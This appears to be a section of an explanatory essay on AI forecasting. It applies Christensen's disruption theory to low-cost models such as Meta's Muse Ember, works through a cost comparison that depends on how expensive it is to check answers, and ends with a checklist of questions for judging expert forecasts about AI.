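### Cheap models and disruption

Christensen's theory is more useful for forecasting who will sell AI than what AI will be able to do. A cheap model that performs worse than the best ones, but sells to people who don't need the best, looks like a disruptive technology. Muse Ember, a low-cost model that Meta introduced in 2026, may be an example.

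Whether a buyer should prefer a cheap model depends on the cost of checking its work. Suppose a cheap model charges two cents an attempt and succeeds half the time, while an expensive one charges $1 and succeeds 90% of the time. If a computer can check the answers for free and buyers can retry after a failure, a correct answer costs an average of four cents from the cheap model and $1.11 from the expensive one. If checking each attempt takes $5 of a person's time, a correct answer costs about $10 from the cheap model and $6.70 from the expensive one. Cheap models should therefore replace the best ones first in work that is easy to check and last in work that is hard to check.

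Ember is not a clear example of disruption. It came from Meta, a very large company that was already selling more powerful models, rather than from a newcomer. The theory also requires the leading products to have become better than most customers need, and experts judged that this had not happened in 78% of Christensen's own cases. AI may already be good enough to summarise an email, but Epoch AI's results suggest that it is not yet good enough for much professional work.

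In early 2026, there was little sign that cheap models were taking the market. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. This growth came despite fierce price competition from open models, which anyone can download and run. These figures don't rule out later disruption, because an established company's sales can keep growing for years while a disruptive product improves, as Kodak's film sales did.

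If it did happen, laboratory staff could forecast every benchmark result correctly and still misjudge their employers' profits. The lost revenue might also slow the research, because the companies pay for computing power with money from sales. But the success of a cheap model would hardly reassure someone worried about what AI can do, since it would give many more people access to a capable system.

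### Questions to ask about a forecast

A reader who meets an expert's forecast about AI could start with these questions:

- What would have to happen, by what date, for the forecast to be wrong? The AAAI survey's question about scaling had no date, so its respondents cannot lose.
- What is the probability? Fermi's "remote possibility" turned out to mean one in ten.
- Is the forecast about what AI will be able to do, how much of it people will buy, or how it will change their lives? An expert on the first may know little about the other two.
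- Which trend is the forecaster extending, and for how long has it held? A forecast that assumes Anthropic's recent pace will continue depends heavily on whether that pace was 1.1 or 2.9 times the old one.
- If the forecaster thinks one approach will fail, how likely are all the others, taken together, to succeed?
- What does the forecaster stand to gain, and from which answer? Investors, regulators and rival researchers may reward different ones.
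- Does the forecast rest on private evidence, and has anyone independent seen it?
- What else did the same person predict at the time, including the things that never happened?
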